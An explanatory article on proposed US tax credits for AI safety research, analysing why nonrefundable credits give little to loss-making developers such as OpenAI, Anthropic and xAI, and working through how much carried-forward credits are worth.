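# Nonrefundable tax credits and loss-making frontier AI developers

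## What a tax credit is and what a credit for AI safety would do

A tax credit is an amount that a taxpayer subtracts directly from its tax bill. Governments use credits to pay companies for things the market rewards too little, and the United States has had one for research since 1981. In 2025 an advocacy group and two law professors separately proposed a safety credit for what AI developers spend on safety research and safeguards.

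Most US business credits are nonrefundable, which means they can reduce the tax a company owes but the government never pays them out in cash. A developer with large tax losses usually owes no income tax, so a nonrefundable safety credit would give it nothing in the year it does the work.

### From income to tax bill

A US corporation works out its federal income tax in a fixed order. It starts with its income, which is mostly what customers pay it, and subtracts deductions, which are costs that tax law recognises, such as wages, rent and interest. Companies have also been able to deduct research costs since 1954, according to *Bad breaks*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

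If a company's deductions exceed its income, it has a tax loss (which can differ widely from the loss in its published accounts) and owes no tax for the year. It keeps the loss as a carryforward, which it can also subtract from its income in later profitable years, though carryforwards can cancel at most 80% of a year's income. The company owes 21% of the remaining taxable income, and then subtracts any credits from that tax.

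Under the general business credit limit, a large company can use business credits, including the research credit, to cancel only about 75% of its income tax in a year. Minimum tax aside, it must still pay a quarter of its regular tax above $25,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). The company can carry unused credits back one year or forward up to 20.

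The table shows a hypothetical company with $500 million of income, $400 million of deductions and $50 million of unused losses from earlier years. It covers an ordinary year, the same year with either a further $5 million deduction or a $5 million credit, and a year in which the company's costs rise to $600 million.

| $ million | Ordinary year | With $5m more deductions | With a $5m credit | Loss year with a $5m credit |
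|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Deductions | 400 | 405 | 400 | 600 |
| Past losses used | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Taxable income | 50 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| Tax at 21% | 10.5 | 9.45 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Credit used | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Tax bill | 10.5 | 9.45 | 5.5 | 0 |

The deduction saves the company $1.05 million, because each dollar of it removes a dollar of income on which the company would have paid 21 cents. The credit saves the full $5 million. In the loss year the company still earns its credit and can carry it forward, but it pays zero with the credit and zero without it. (An extra deduction would do no better that year. It would only make the carried-forward loss bigger.)

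### Four ways to deliver a credit

Congress can leave a credit nonrefundable, so that a company with no tax to pay carries it forward to use against future tax. It can make the credit refundable, so that the government pays the unused part in cash. It can allow a payroll-tax offset, which lets the company use the credit against taxes it owes as an employer, whether or not it makes a profit. Or it can make the credit transferable, so that the company can sell it for cash to another taxpayer to use against their own tax.

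The research credit is nonrefundable for most companies, and the Congressional Research Service says that firms with net losses cannot use it. Very young, very small firms can apply up to $500,000 a year of the credit against payroll taxes, a cap that Congress had recently doubled when Kaercher (2023) described it in testimony to a House committee. The Congressional Research Service lists several remedies, including a refund, a wider payroll offset and the removal of the general business credit limit. Removing the limit would help a company with a small tax bill but not a company with no tax bill, which would have no tax for the credit to offset.

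### The proposals

The most concrete plan for a safety credit is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page March 2025 memo from the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer would get a credit of 25% of its qualifying investment in AI security research and responsible development. To claim it, the developer would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, redacted where necessary for security. It would also have to keep a public Responsible Scaling Policy setting out how it assesses its models' risks and what safeguards it applies. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

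The list of qualifying research is broad. It includes alignment (work on getting AI systems to act in line with human values) and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, bias and "human-AI collaboration". A developer could raise its spending on those last three without addressing the risks that make people want a safety credit.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the group was pressing Republicans to put the credit into that year's budget reconciliation package. Congress passed the package that summer without it. (The law did restore the immediate deduction for research costs.)

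The memo does not cover companies that owe no tax. Haykel's longer explainer for the same group, *AI Security Tax Incentives*, mentions them in one footnote, which suggests that the credit could be "refundable, transferable, or tradeable" for developers operating at a loss. Haykel does not choose among these options or work out how much any of them would pay.

Haykel's worked example has a different problem, which is that it treats the credit as a deduction. An imaginary developer, Matrix, has $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending, so at 25% it earns a $10 million credit. Haykel then treats the $10 million as income that Matrix need not pay tax on. A real credit would cut Matrix's tax from $210 million to $200 million. Exempting $10 million of income cuts it only to $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million, or 5.25% of the safety spending. A bill based on this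 example would provide about a fifth of the incentive that the group advertises.

In *Racing to Safety*, an article in the SMU Law Review, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) argue that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the labs keep the rewards of more powerful systems while everyone shares the worst risks. They propose a tax credit for safety research and tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, went further and proposed escalating tax penalties for developers that fail to comply.

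Eyal-Cohen and Arbel do not discuss labs that owe no tax in the abstract of either version of their paper, and Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, does not discuss them in a detailed review of the draft. This omission matters for the proposed package because the tools Narotzki describes work very differently in a loss year. Faster or larger deductions would only add to a tax loss, while a direct research subsidy, which Narotzki also lists, would still be paid. The threat to take benefits back has little force against a developer that has not yet received any.

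### Credits in place of mandates

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an April essay in AI Frontiers, gives a political reason for Congress to use a tax credit instead of requiring safety work. It argues that Washington sees AI as a race with China, and that there is little organised support for mandates or prohibitions. A tax credit imposes no compliance costs, and no senator has to argue for restricting American companies.

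That premise looks weaker than it did in April. In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. However, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the White House remained firmly against regulating AI.

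If mandates come, a credit will partly pay developers for work the law already requires. Arbel would still want a credit, arguing that nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good standards, and that research funded by credits now would give later regulators a basis for writing them.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical model of the AI supply chain, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at public expense. Audits and fines in the same model also raise safety investment and need no extra public money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and so might slow adoption. Unlike the subsidies in the model, a nonrefundable credit for a company with no tax to pay costs the Treasury nothing this year, because the company receives no money from it this year.

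Arbel also argues that a safety credit would change how a company allocates its resources. The model is the credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which dates from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies already had plenty of money, so the credit solved what Arbel calls an allocation problem rather than a financing problem, by changing where the next dollar went. (The Act also gave these drugs seven years of market exclusivity, so the credit alone does not explain the hundreds of approvals that followed.) A safety credit would similarly encourage research directors to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips to safety work. As evidence that labs need this incentive, Arbel cites OpenAI, which publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1% to 2%.

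This could well be right for a company that pays tax. The argument depends on the credit making safety work cheaper when the research director decides. Arbel does not discuss companies with years of losses ahead. At such a company, the director is comparing engineers today with a tax saving at some unknown date, and that saving seems unlikely to change many decisions about chips.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post by Polak on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, sketched a scheme in which a lab would deduct a safety researcher's salary in the ordinary way and then deduct half of it a second time. At a 21% tax rate, the second deduction would be worth 10.5% of the salary. One objection Polak listed was that most AI labs were making losses and so could not benefit without some special feature, such as a refundable credit or the right to claim the relief once they had a taxable profit.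 The carryforward already lets US companies wait for a profit, so of these two features only the refundable credit would change much.

For Polak, the "crucial problem" was that no tax credit can match what a lab stands to gain from a breakthrough in capabilities, so labs might take the money without spending more on safety. Polak also wondered whether labs are short of talented researchers rather than cash, and concluded that the idea had more problems than benefits so far. Making the credit refundable would address the problem of losses, which Polak did not treat as the main obstacle, but not these other doubts.

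### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to create a tax credit for AI safety spending. The most similar in form is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), which would give companies a credit for training workers in AI. FedScoop reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, back the bill.

The bill closest in purpose to a tax credit for AI safety is H.R. 6402, which went to the House science committee in December 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. It would have the National Academy of Sciences set up grants for safe AI models and research. Unlike a nonrefundable credit, a grant is worth the same to its recipient in a loss year as in a profitable one. A 2026 Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would instead impose an excise tax on "systemically important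 AI activity".

### The example credit

Suppose Congress enacts a safety credit at the 25% rate. A developer with $100 million of qualifying safety spending would earn a $25 million credit (the "example credit").

How much the developer must spend to earn a given credit depends on whether the 25% rate applies to all its qualifying spending, once that exceeds the previous year's, or only to the increase. Americans for Responsible Innovation left this unclear. A developer that raised its spending from $80 million to $100 million would earn $25 million under the first reading and $5 million under the second. Haykel's arithmetic for Matrix fits the first reading, since it applies the rate to all the qualifying investment. But Haykel also writes that the rule is meant to avoid "subsidizing existing investments", which fits only the second.

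Both versions of the credit have problems. If a developer must increase its spending to qualify, one that goes from $100 million to $100.1 million collects about $25 million, while one that stays at $100 million collects nothing. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra dollar this year raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so a developer whose spending keeps growing gains 25 cents now and loses 25 cents a year later. The original research credit of 1981 had a similar problem. It was also 25%, on spending above a baseline that was usually the average of the previous three years, so an extra dollar of research raised the baseline for each of the next three years. The Congressional Research Service recounts the complaints about this formula, which Congress changed in 1989.

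For simplicity, the example assumes that the full $100 million counts toward the credit. It also leaves out a rule that Congress might well copy from the research credit, which requires a company to reduce its deductions by the amount of the credit. That rule would cost a taxpaying developer 21% of the $25 million credit, or $5.25 million.

If the safety credit falls under the general business credit limit, a developer needs a tax bill of about $33.3 million before credits to use the full $25 million in the year it earns the credit. At a 21% tax rate, that requires about $159 million of taxable income after subtracting past losses. The developer needs more income if it also claims the research credit, which is subject to the same limit.

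## Finding out whether an AI developer owes tax

US tax returns are confidential, so outsiders must estimate a company's tax position from its published accounts, and those accounts can be very misleading. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but hardly any of that loss counts for tax purposes. If Anthropic owes no tax for the year, the most likely reason is the deduction it gets when its employees receive their shares.

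An analyst can estimate a developer's taxable income by starting with its reported loss and removing changes in the value of the company's own financing, which don't count for tax. The analyst then replaces the accounting cost of staff shares with the tax deduction for them, checks how the company deducts research and equipment, and subtracts losses from earlier years. If the developer belongs to a larger group, the estimate should cover the whole group.

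### Losses on a company's own financing

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering (IPO). According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), $72.4 billion of its half-year loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised to the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

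A company cannot deduct the change in the notes' value. It still gets no deduction when the notes convert into shares, because a company has no taxable gain or loss on issuing its own stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the conversion has in effect already happened.

The operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million. That leaves about $7.7 billion of losses from outside operations, which Nolan does not break down. If some of that is interest, Anthropic can deduct it only up to the sum of its interest income and 30% of its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so interest alone is unlikely to produce a large tax loss.

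Anthropic also earns interest. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which at a 4% return would earn more than $5 billion a year. That interest would all be taxable, but the operating figures don't include it. The money Anthropic raises from investors isn't income, including its share of the $81.3 billion raised in the November IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

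Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which leaves out the accounting cost of share awards and non-cash gifts to charity. On that basis it made about $1.6 billion in the half-year.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Adjustment ($bn) | Result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net loss | | −80.7 |
| Remove fair-value changes on convertible notes | +72.4 | −8.3 |
| Remove other items outside operations | +7.7 | −0.7 |
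| Remove accounting cost of share awards and non-cash gifts | +2.3 | 1.6 |

(Rounding accounts for the small differences.)

Leaving out the gifts is about right for tax, since a corporation can deduct gifts only up to about a tenth of its taxable income. The treatment of gifts mattered more in the third quarter, when Anthropic went from an operating profit back to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing, which attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The computing bill is an ordinary deductible cost, but most of the donation charge probably gives no deduction this year.

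Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15% on revenue of $17 billion. That is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, which brings the total for the first nine months of 2026 to about $4.2 billion.

If Anthropic got no tax deduction for shares, past losses could cancel at most 80% of the $4.2 billion, so it would owe 21% of the remaining $830 million, or about $175 million. That is well above the roughly $33.3 million needed to use the whole example credit, though Anthropic's research credits would offset some of that tax.

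### The deduction for employees' shares

Accounting and tax rules value a share award at different times, so the two amounts can be very different. In the accounts, the cost is the award's value on the day the company granted it, spread over the years the employee works to earn it. For tax, the company generally deducts what the share is worth when the employee receives it. If Anthropic promised someone a share when it was worth $5 and delivered it when it was worth $83, the accounts would show a cost of $5 and the tax return a deduction of $83. For a stock option (a right to buy a share at a fixed price), the deduction is the share's value when the employee uses the option, minus the price the employee pays.

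Employee stock awards could give Anthropic about $227 billion of deductions at its IPO price of $83 a share, after subtracting what employees must pay for their options. That is about six times the total revenue it had reported from the start of 2023 to September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the final prospectus listed 1.77 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met.

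*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day just above $97. At that price, the figure is about $267 billion. Both figures are upper estimates at their respective share prices. Some employees will leave before their awards vest, and a company gets no deduction for certain tax-favoured options if employees hold the shares for long enough. A listed company can also deduct at most $1 million of pay for each of its top executives.

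Private companies often attach two conditions to stock units: a period of service and a listing or sale of the company. When the company lists, all the units whose holders have already served long enough can turn into shares at about the same time, giving the company several years' worth of deductions in a single tax year. The 1.03 billion units in the prospectus had not met their service condition by November 19, the day trading began, so they did not turn into shares at the listing. EconoTimes does not report how many other units did.

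At $83 a share, about 50 million units would offset the entire $4.2 billion of adjusted profit from the first nine months. A good fourth quarter and some interest income might raise that number to 100 million. Employees still held 2.8 billion options and units after that date, so 100 million is under 4% of what remained. Options that employees exercised earlier in the year also count. I would be surprised if the total for 2026 fell short, and my best guess is that Anthropic will report a loss on its 2026 tax return.

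Later years depend on how fast profits grow. If the remaining stock units vest evenly over four years, they will give Anthropic about $21 billion of deductions a year at the IPO price, before any options. Its third-quarter profit on the adjusted measure comes to about $10 billion a year, so that profit would have to double before Anthropic owed regular tax on its operations. With revenue up 47% in a single quarter, this could happen in 2027 or 2028. A higher share price would push the date back, because it makes every award a bigger deduction. (Employees owe income tax on their gains from most of these awards, so the Treasury still collects a great deal of money from Anthropic's success.)

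### Research and equipment

Accounting rules treat most research as a cost of the year it happens. From 2022 to 2024, tax law instead required companies to spread the cost of domestic research over five years and foreign research over 15. Section 174A of the tax code, which Congress enacted in July 2025, restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software development, for tax years beginning in 2025 or later. Companies must still deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years.

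A hypothetical developer has $10 billion of revenue and $12 billion of costs, including $8 billion of domestic research, so it loses $2 billion. Under the old rule, it could deduct only a tenth of the research costs in the first year. Its deductions would be $4.8 billion, its taxable income $5.2 billion and its tax about $1.1 billion. Under section 174A, it has a $2 billion tax loss and owes nothing.

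The old rule was hard on young research companies, but it made some of them owe tax that a nonrefundable credit could reduce. The 2025 package removed that liability, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the safety credit included in the same package.

Anthropic's domestic research costs need no adjustment, because under section 174A they are now deducted at the same time in the accounts and on the tax return. Any research at its foreign offices would make its taxable income somewhat higher than the adjusted figure.

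A company can still choose to spread its domestic research costs over several years, and a developer might consider this to create taxable income and use up a credit. This wouldn't bring in cash. To use the $25 million example credit, the developer would have to create a $33.3 million tax bill and pay the $8.3 million the credit doesn't cover, in return for larger deductions later.

Equipment matters most for developers that own their data centres. The 2025 law lets a company deduct the full cost of most new equipment, including servers, in the year it starts using the equipment, while in its accounts it spreads that cost over several years. A developer that is buying chips quickly can therefore have a tax loss much larger than its operating loss.

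A developer that rents computing power deducts the cost as it uses that power. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic gets no deduction for signing those contracts.

### Past losses and the tax note

IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives a net loss of $42 billion for 2025. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion and its operating loss in the first half was $2.1 billion, so a large part of the $42 billion probably came from financing charges that never count for tax and so can't be carried forward.

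The income tax note in a company's accounts gives its actual carryforward figure. These estimates use operating results because the figures from Anthropic's and SpaceX's notes were not available. Anyone drafting a bill should get the notes and replace the estimates with the reported figures.

*Income Taxes*, a note from the accounts of a much smaller loss-making company, for example, lists $130 million for net operating losses at the end of 2025. This is the tax those losses could save. At the company's combined federal and state rate of 22.6%, the losses themselves come to about $575 million. The note also lists $29.7 million for tax credits, which needs no such conversion.

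The same note lists $127 million for research costs the company has yet to deduct, up from $90 million a year earlier. Section 174A was already in force, so the company was evidently still spreading deductions for some of its research costs over several years, either because the work was done abroad or because it chose to. The note also shows that a loss on issuing convertible preferred stock brought no tax saving, much like the loss on Anthropic's notes.

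A tax note will usually also include a valuation allowance, which is the part of the future tax savings that the company doubts it will ever use. A large allowance for credits is a sign that another nonrefundable credit would also go unused.

Two legal limits restrict the use of a developer's losses. After a large change in ownership, the losses a company can use each year from before the change are limited to roughly its value at the time of the change multiplied by an interest rate the IRS publishes. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could still use billions of dollars of losses a year. The second limit is that a parent company can combine its tax return with a subsidiary's only if it owns at least 80% of the subsidiary. Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI are far below that, so neither investor can put the developer's losses or credits on its own return.

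### OpenAI

Reports of OpenAI's net loss for 2025 conflict. The best figure is $60.4 billion, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traces to an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. The operating loss in that statement is more useful for tax purposes. It was $20.9 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. The other $39.5 billion of the net loss arose outside operations.

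Without the unusual items, Anthropic is close to a profit, but OpenAI is not. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, and computing bills are generally deductible. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10.9 billion. At that pace, it loses more than $40 billion a year before deducting anything for employees' shares.

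OpenAI may have fewer losses to carry forward than it has incurred. Until its restructuring in October 2025, it ran its business through a limited liability company under a nonprofit parent. The tax code treats a limited liability company with several owners as a partnership unless the company chooses otherwise. A partnership pays no income tax itself, and its losses and credits pass to its owners. If OpenAI kept that default, most of its losses from before the restructuring went to investors such as Microsoft, and the new corporation began with few of its own.

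This would also have changed the value of a safety credit. A partnership's credits pass to its partners, so a profitable corporate partner could have used its share of a nonrefundable credit immediately, even while OpenAI was losing money. Now that OpenAI's business is in a corporation, the corporation keeps the credit and can't use it until it makes a profit.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the AI developer xAI on February 2, 2026, and listed its shares on June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). A safety credit that xAI earned would now offset the tax of the whole SpaceX group, so its use would depend on whether the group owes tax rather than on whether xAI itself makes money.

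The SpaceX group had an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025 and another $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). In 2025, Starlink, the satellite internet business, made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion, while the AI business lost about $6.4 billion and the rocket business lost a little.

SpaceX restated its 2025 figures as if it had owned xAI all along, but it can't do the same on its tax return. For 2025 the two companies would have filed separately, with SpaceX's profits on one return and xAI's losses on another. Their results combine for tax only from the acquisition onwards, and the group can use xAI's earlier losses only within the limit that applies after a change of ownership.

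From 2026 on, the group's losses will probably be larger for tax purposes than in its accounts. SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 was about $20.7 billion, including $12.7 billion for AI, and exceeded its revenue of $18.7 billion. If spending continues at roughly that rate and most of the equipment qualifies for the immediate deduction, the tax losses will be far larger than the accounting losses. SpaceX's employees also have shares, which has the same effect as at Anthropic.

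### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the minimum tax

Google, Meta and Microsoft develop AI inside groups that make tens of billions of dollars in profit a year. Their AI teams may well spend more than they bring in, but the group pays the tax, so a nonrefundable credit would reduce its tax bill in the year it earned the credit.

The 2025 law's faster deductions for research and equipment also reduced their regular tax. A second tax, the corporate alternative minimum tax, limits how far the total can fall. Since 2023, companies whose profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years have had to pay the difference if their regular tax comes to less than 15% of an adjusted version of the profit in their published accounts.

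Suppose a company has $50 billion of profit in its accounts and $20 billion of taxable income. Its regular tax is $4.2 billion and the minimum is $7.5 billion, so it pays a top-up of $3.3 billion. An extra $1 billion deduction that does not appear in its accounts would cut its regular tax by $210 million but raise the top-up by the same amount, so the company would save nothing.

A credit works better because the general business credit limit applies to the regular tax and the top-up together. The company could save the full $25 million of the example credit if its other credits left room under the limit. This would require Congress to add the safety credit to the list of general business credits. If Congress instead exempted some income from tax, as in Haykel's worked example, a company paying the top-up would get no benefit.

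In the third quarter of 2025, Meta took a $15.9 billion charge, mostly because it expected the minimum tax to cancel out tax savings it had been counting on. The new law had lowered its regular tax so far that those savings would no longer reduce its total tax.

The minimum tax could in principle also apply to a developer like Anthropic, because it is based on profit in the company's accounts and so does not allow the huge deduction for employees' shares. But those accounts also include losses of $42 billion in 2025 and about $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly on Anthropic's notes. If those losses count, Anthropic would need more than $107 billion of profit across 2027 and 2028 to bring its average for 2026 to 2028 above the $1 billion threshold. Treasury guidance may let companies exclude some changes in fair value, but without them Anthropic's recent results are close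 to zero, which is also well below the threshold.

### Who owes tax now, who may soon and who will not for years

| Developer | Evidence | Federal income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | Large group profits, with a 15% minimum tax | Owes now |
| Anthropic | Adjusted operating profit of about $2.5bn in the third quarter of 2026, but up to $227bn of share deductions to come at the IPO price | May owe soon |
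| xAI (SpaceX group) | Operating loss of $1.9bn in the first quarter of 2026, and heavy spending on equipment | Probably not for years |
| OpenAI | Adjusted operating loss of about $10.9bn in the third quarter of 2026 | Probably not for years |

Anthropic's tax position is the hardest to determine. The company warns investors in its filing that it expects its losses to continue, but accounting losses are a poor guide to whether it owes tax. It could owe some tax as soon as its profit in a year exceeds that year's share deductions, no matter how large its carryforwards are. The first tax bill might be small, and Anthropic's existing research credits could offset most of the tax that a safety credit could otherwise offset.

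SpaceX could become more likely to owe tax if it slowed its spending on data centres, since Starlink's profits alone are already large enough to produce a tax bill. OpenAI's business would have to change much more. For both companies, past losses matter less than whether they are still losing money, though past losses will delay their use of credits even after they become profitable.

Better evidence on Anthropic should come in early 2027, with its first annual report as a listed company. Accounting rules now require listed companies to disclose how much federal income tax they paid, separately from state and foreign tax. The report's tax note should also give the size of Anthropic's carryforwards and the effect of the shares employees received at the listing.

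## Working out what a carried-forward credit is worth

A credit that a developer can't use this year is worth less than its face value, because the saving comes later and may never come. The $25 million credit in the example is worth about $22 million today if the developer uses it in three years, and less than $14 million if the developer must first use up $4 billion of older credits.

Many carried-forward credits are never used. In *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) estimate that companies that had to carry forward both research deductions and research credits will use only about a fifth of the credits before they expire.

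To value a credit, an analyst needs to know when the developer will owe tax, and how much of that tax its older losses and credits will cancel first.

### The order for using losses and credits

A developer that starts to make a taxable profit must use its losses from earlier years before its other tax benefits. Under section 172 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Net operating loss deduction*), losses from 2018 onwards never expire. As of late October 2026, the section still capped their use at 80% of a year's income.

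Since credits expire and these losses don't, a company would often prefer to save its losses and use its credits. Section 172 prevents this. If a company doesn't claim a past loss against income that the loss could have cancelled, it forfeits that part of the loss.

The 80% cap applies only to past losses. Deductions from the current year, such as the deduction for employees' shares, can cancel all of the year's income and leave no tax for a credit to reduce.

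Suppose a developer has $10 billion of income in its first profitable year and more past losses than it can use. After it deducts the losses it can use, section 38 of the Internal Revenue Code allows credits to cancel about 75% of the tax on the remaining income.

| First profitable year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Income after the year's own deductions | 10,000 |
| Past losses used (80% of income) | 8,000 |
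| Taxable income | 2,000 |
| Tax at 21% | 420 |
| Most that credits can cancel | 315 |
| Tax the developer must still pay | 105 |

While the developer still has past losses to deduct, it can use about $3 million of credits for every $100 million of income. Once those losses run out, it can use almost $16 million. With no older credits to use first, it would need about $794 million of income to use the whole example credit in one year.

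Anyone drafting a bill should take the limit from the statute, because two Congressional Research Service reports misstate it. *The General Business Credit* (2026) bases the 25% that a company must still pay on regular tax alone, while section 38 bases it on regular tax plus the corporate minimum tax. The difference matters only to companies that owe minimum tax. If a company owes $4.2 billion of regular tax and $3.3 billion of minimum tax, credits could cancel about $5.6 billion under the statute and $6.45 billion under the report's version. The summary of the Service's February report on the research credit is further off, giving the limit as 75% of taxable income. For the developer in the earlier example, that would be $1.5 billion, more than three times its entire tax bill.

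### Older credits

A company must use its oldest credits first. It uses credits from the same year in the order that section 38 lists them, and the research credit is fourth on a list of 41. If Congress added a safety credit at the end of the list, a developer would have to use each year's research credit before that year's safety credit.

This could take a long time, because AI developers can earn very large research credits. In the more popular of the two main versions, the credit is 14% of the qualifying research spending that exceeds half the average for the previous three years. According to the Congressional Research Service, qualifying costs include researchers' wages and rented computer time, which are two of an AI developer's largest expenses.

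Suppose a developer's qualifying costs double every year, from $1 billion to $2 billion, $4 billion and then $8 billion. In the last of those years, it earns a research credit of about $957 million. At $315 million a year, the developer would need just over three years to use that one credit. (Credits it earns in later years don't delay the safety credit, because they come after it.)

A company can't carry a credit back to a year before the credit existed (Internal Revenue Code section 39, *Carryback and carryforward of unused credits*), so it couldn't use the one-year carryback for a safety credit in the credit's first year.

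The Congressional Research Service notes that some credits turn into a deduction if a company hasn't used them after 20 years. If Congress gave the safety credit the same treatment, an expired $25 million credit would save the developer at most $5.25 million, and not until 21 years after the safety work. At a 4% interest rate, that is worth a little over $2 million today.

### After a change of ownership

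A change of ownership can limit a company's use of carried-forward credits, as it can for past losses. The limit applies when shareholders increase their stakes by more than 50 percentage points in total, generally within three years, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). A developer could cross that threshold through several large funding rounds, without anyone buying the whole company.

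Section 382 of the Internal Revenue Code limits how much income old losses can offset each year. Section 383 makes old credits share that limit, so they can offset only the tax on income within the limit that the losses haven't already offset.

Suppose a profitable group buys a small developer worth $5 billion, which has $2 billion of past losses and the example credit of $25 million. If the official interest rate is 3.5%, the yearly limit is 3.5% of $5 billion, or $175 million of income. The past losses use up the whole limit for 11 years, so the group can't use any of the credit until the twelfth. Without those losses, the group could use the full credit in the first year, because the tax on $175 million is about $37 million.

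As with losses, the limit is unlikely to constrain the largest developers. It matters more for smaller safety-focused companies, whose founders may expect a buyer to pay for the unused credits.

### The present-value formula

The present value of a credit is the amount of money today that is worth as much as the tax savings the credit will bring later. The formula is:

PV = C × (u₀ + u₁d + u₂d² + … + u₂₀d²⁰)

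C is the face value of the credit. Each u is the share of the credit that the company uses in a given year, starting with u₀ for the year it earns the credit. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar received a year from now. If the u's add up to less than one, the unused share of the credit expires.

Pecoraro and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.96, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 4.2%. A developer that could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere should use a factor of about 0.91. The table shows the example credit's value at both rates. In the rows with older credits, the developer has $4 billion of those credits to use first and makes its first taxable profit, of $10 billion, three years after earning the example credit. Its past losses do not run out during the period shown.

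| When the developer can use the example credit | Years of waiting | Value at 4.2% ($m) | Value at 10% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| After a short wait | 3 | 22.1 | 18.8 |
| After a long wait | 10 | 16.6 | 9.6 |
| After $4bn of older credits, with income steady at $10bn | 15 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| After $4bn of older credits, with income doubling every year | 6 | 19.6 | 14.1 |

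The credit applies to $100 million of spending, so each value in the table is also the credit's effective rate in percent. A 25% credit with a 15-year wait has an effective rate of 13.6%, or 6% for a developer with better uses for its money.

With steady income, the $4 billion of older credits delays use of the example credit until 12 years after the developer becomes profitable. An analyst who assumed the developer would use the credit in its first profitable year would value it at $22.1 million instead of $13.6 million. If the older credits came to more than about $5.6 billion, the example credit would expire before the developer could use it.

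If income doubles every year, the developer uses up the older credits in its first four profitable years, or sooner if its past losses run out. The income forecast therefore matters more than the choice of interest rate for a developer that might grow this quickly.

Nobody knows the year of use in advance, so the shares in the formula can be averages over several possible futures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer uses the whole credit in year 5, a 30% chance that it does so in year 10 and a 20% chance that it never does. At an interest rate of 4.2%, the credit is worth about $15.2 million. These probabilities already account for the risk of failure, so an analyst should not also raise the interest rate for it.

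### How quickly US companies use their research credits

The best evidence on how long companies wait to use their credits comes from Pecoraro and colleagues, staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress. They used confidential tax returns from about 22,000 corporations that appeared in the IRS's sample every year from 2010 to 2017. These companies accounted for about 70% of the credit-eligible research spending of US corporations.

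For each year from 2012 to 2016, they recorded the deductions and credits each company earned from its research. They then tracked these through later tax returns, counting a carried-forward credit as used only after the company had used all its older ones.

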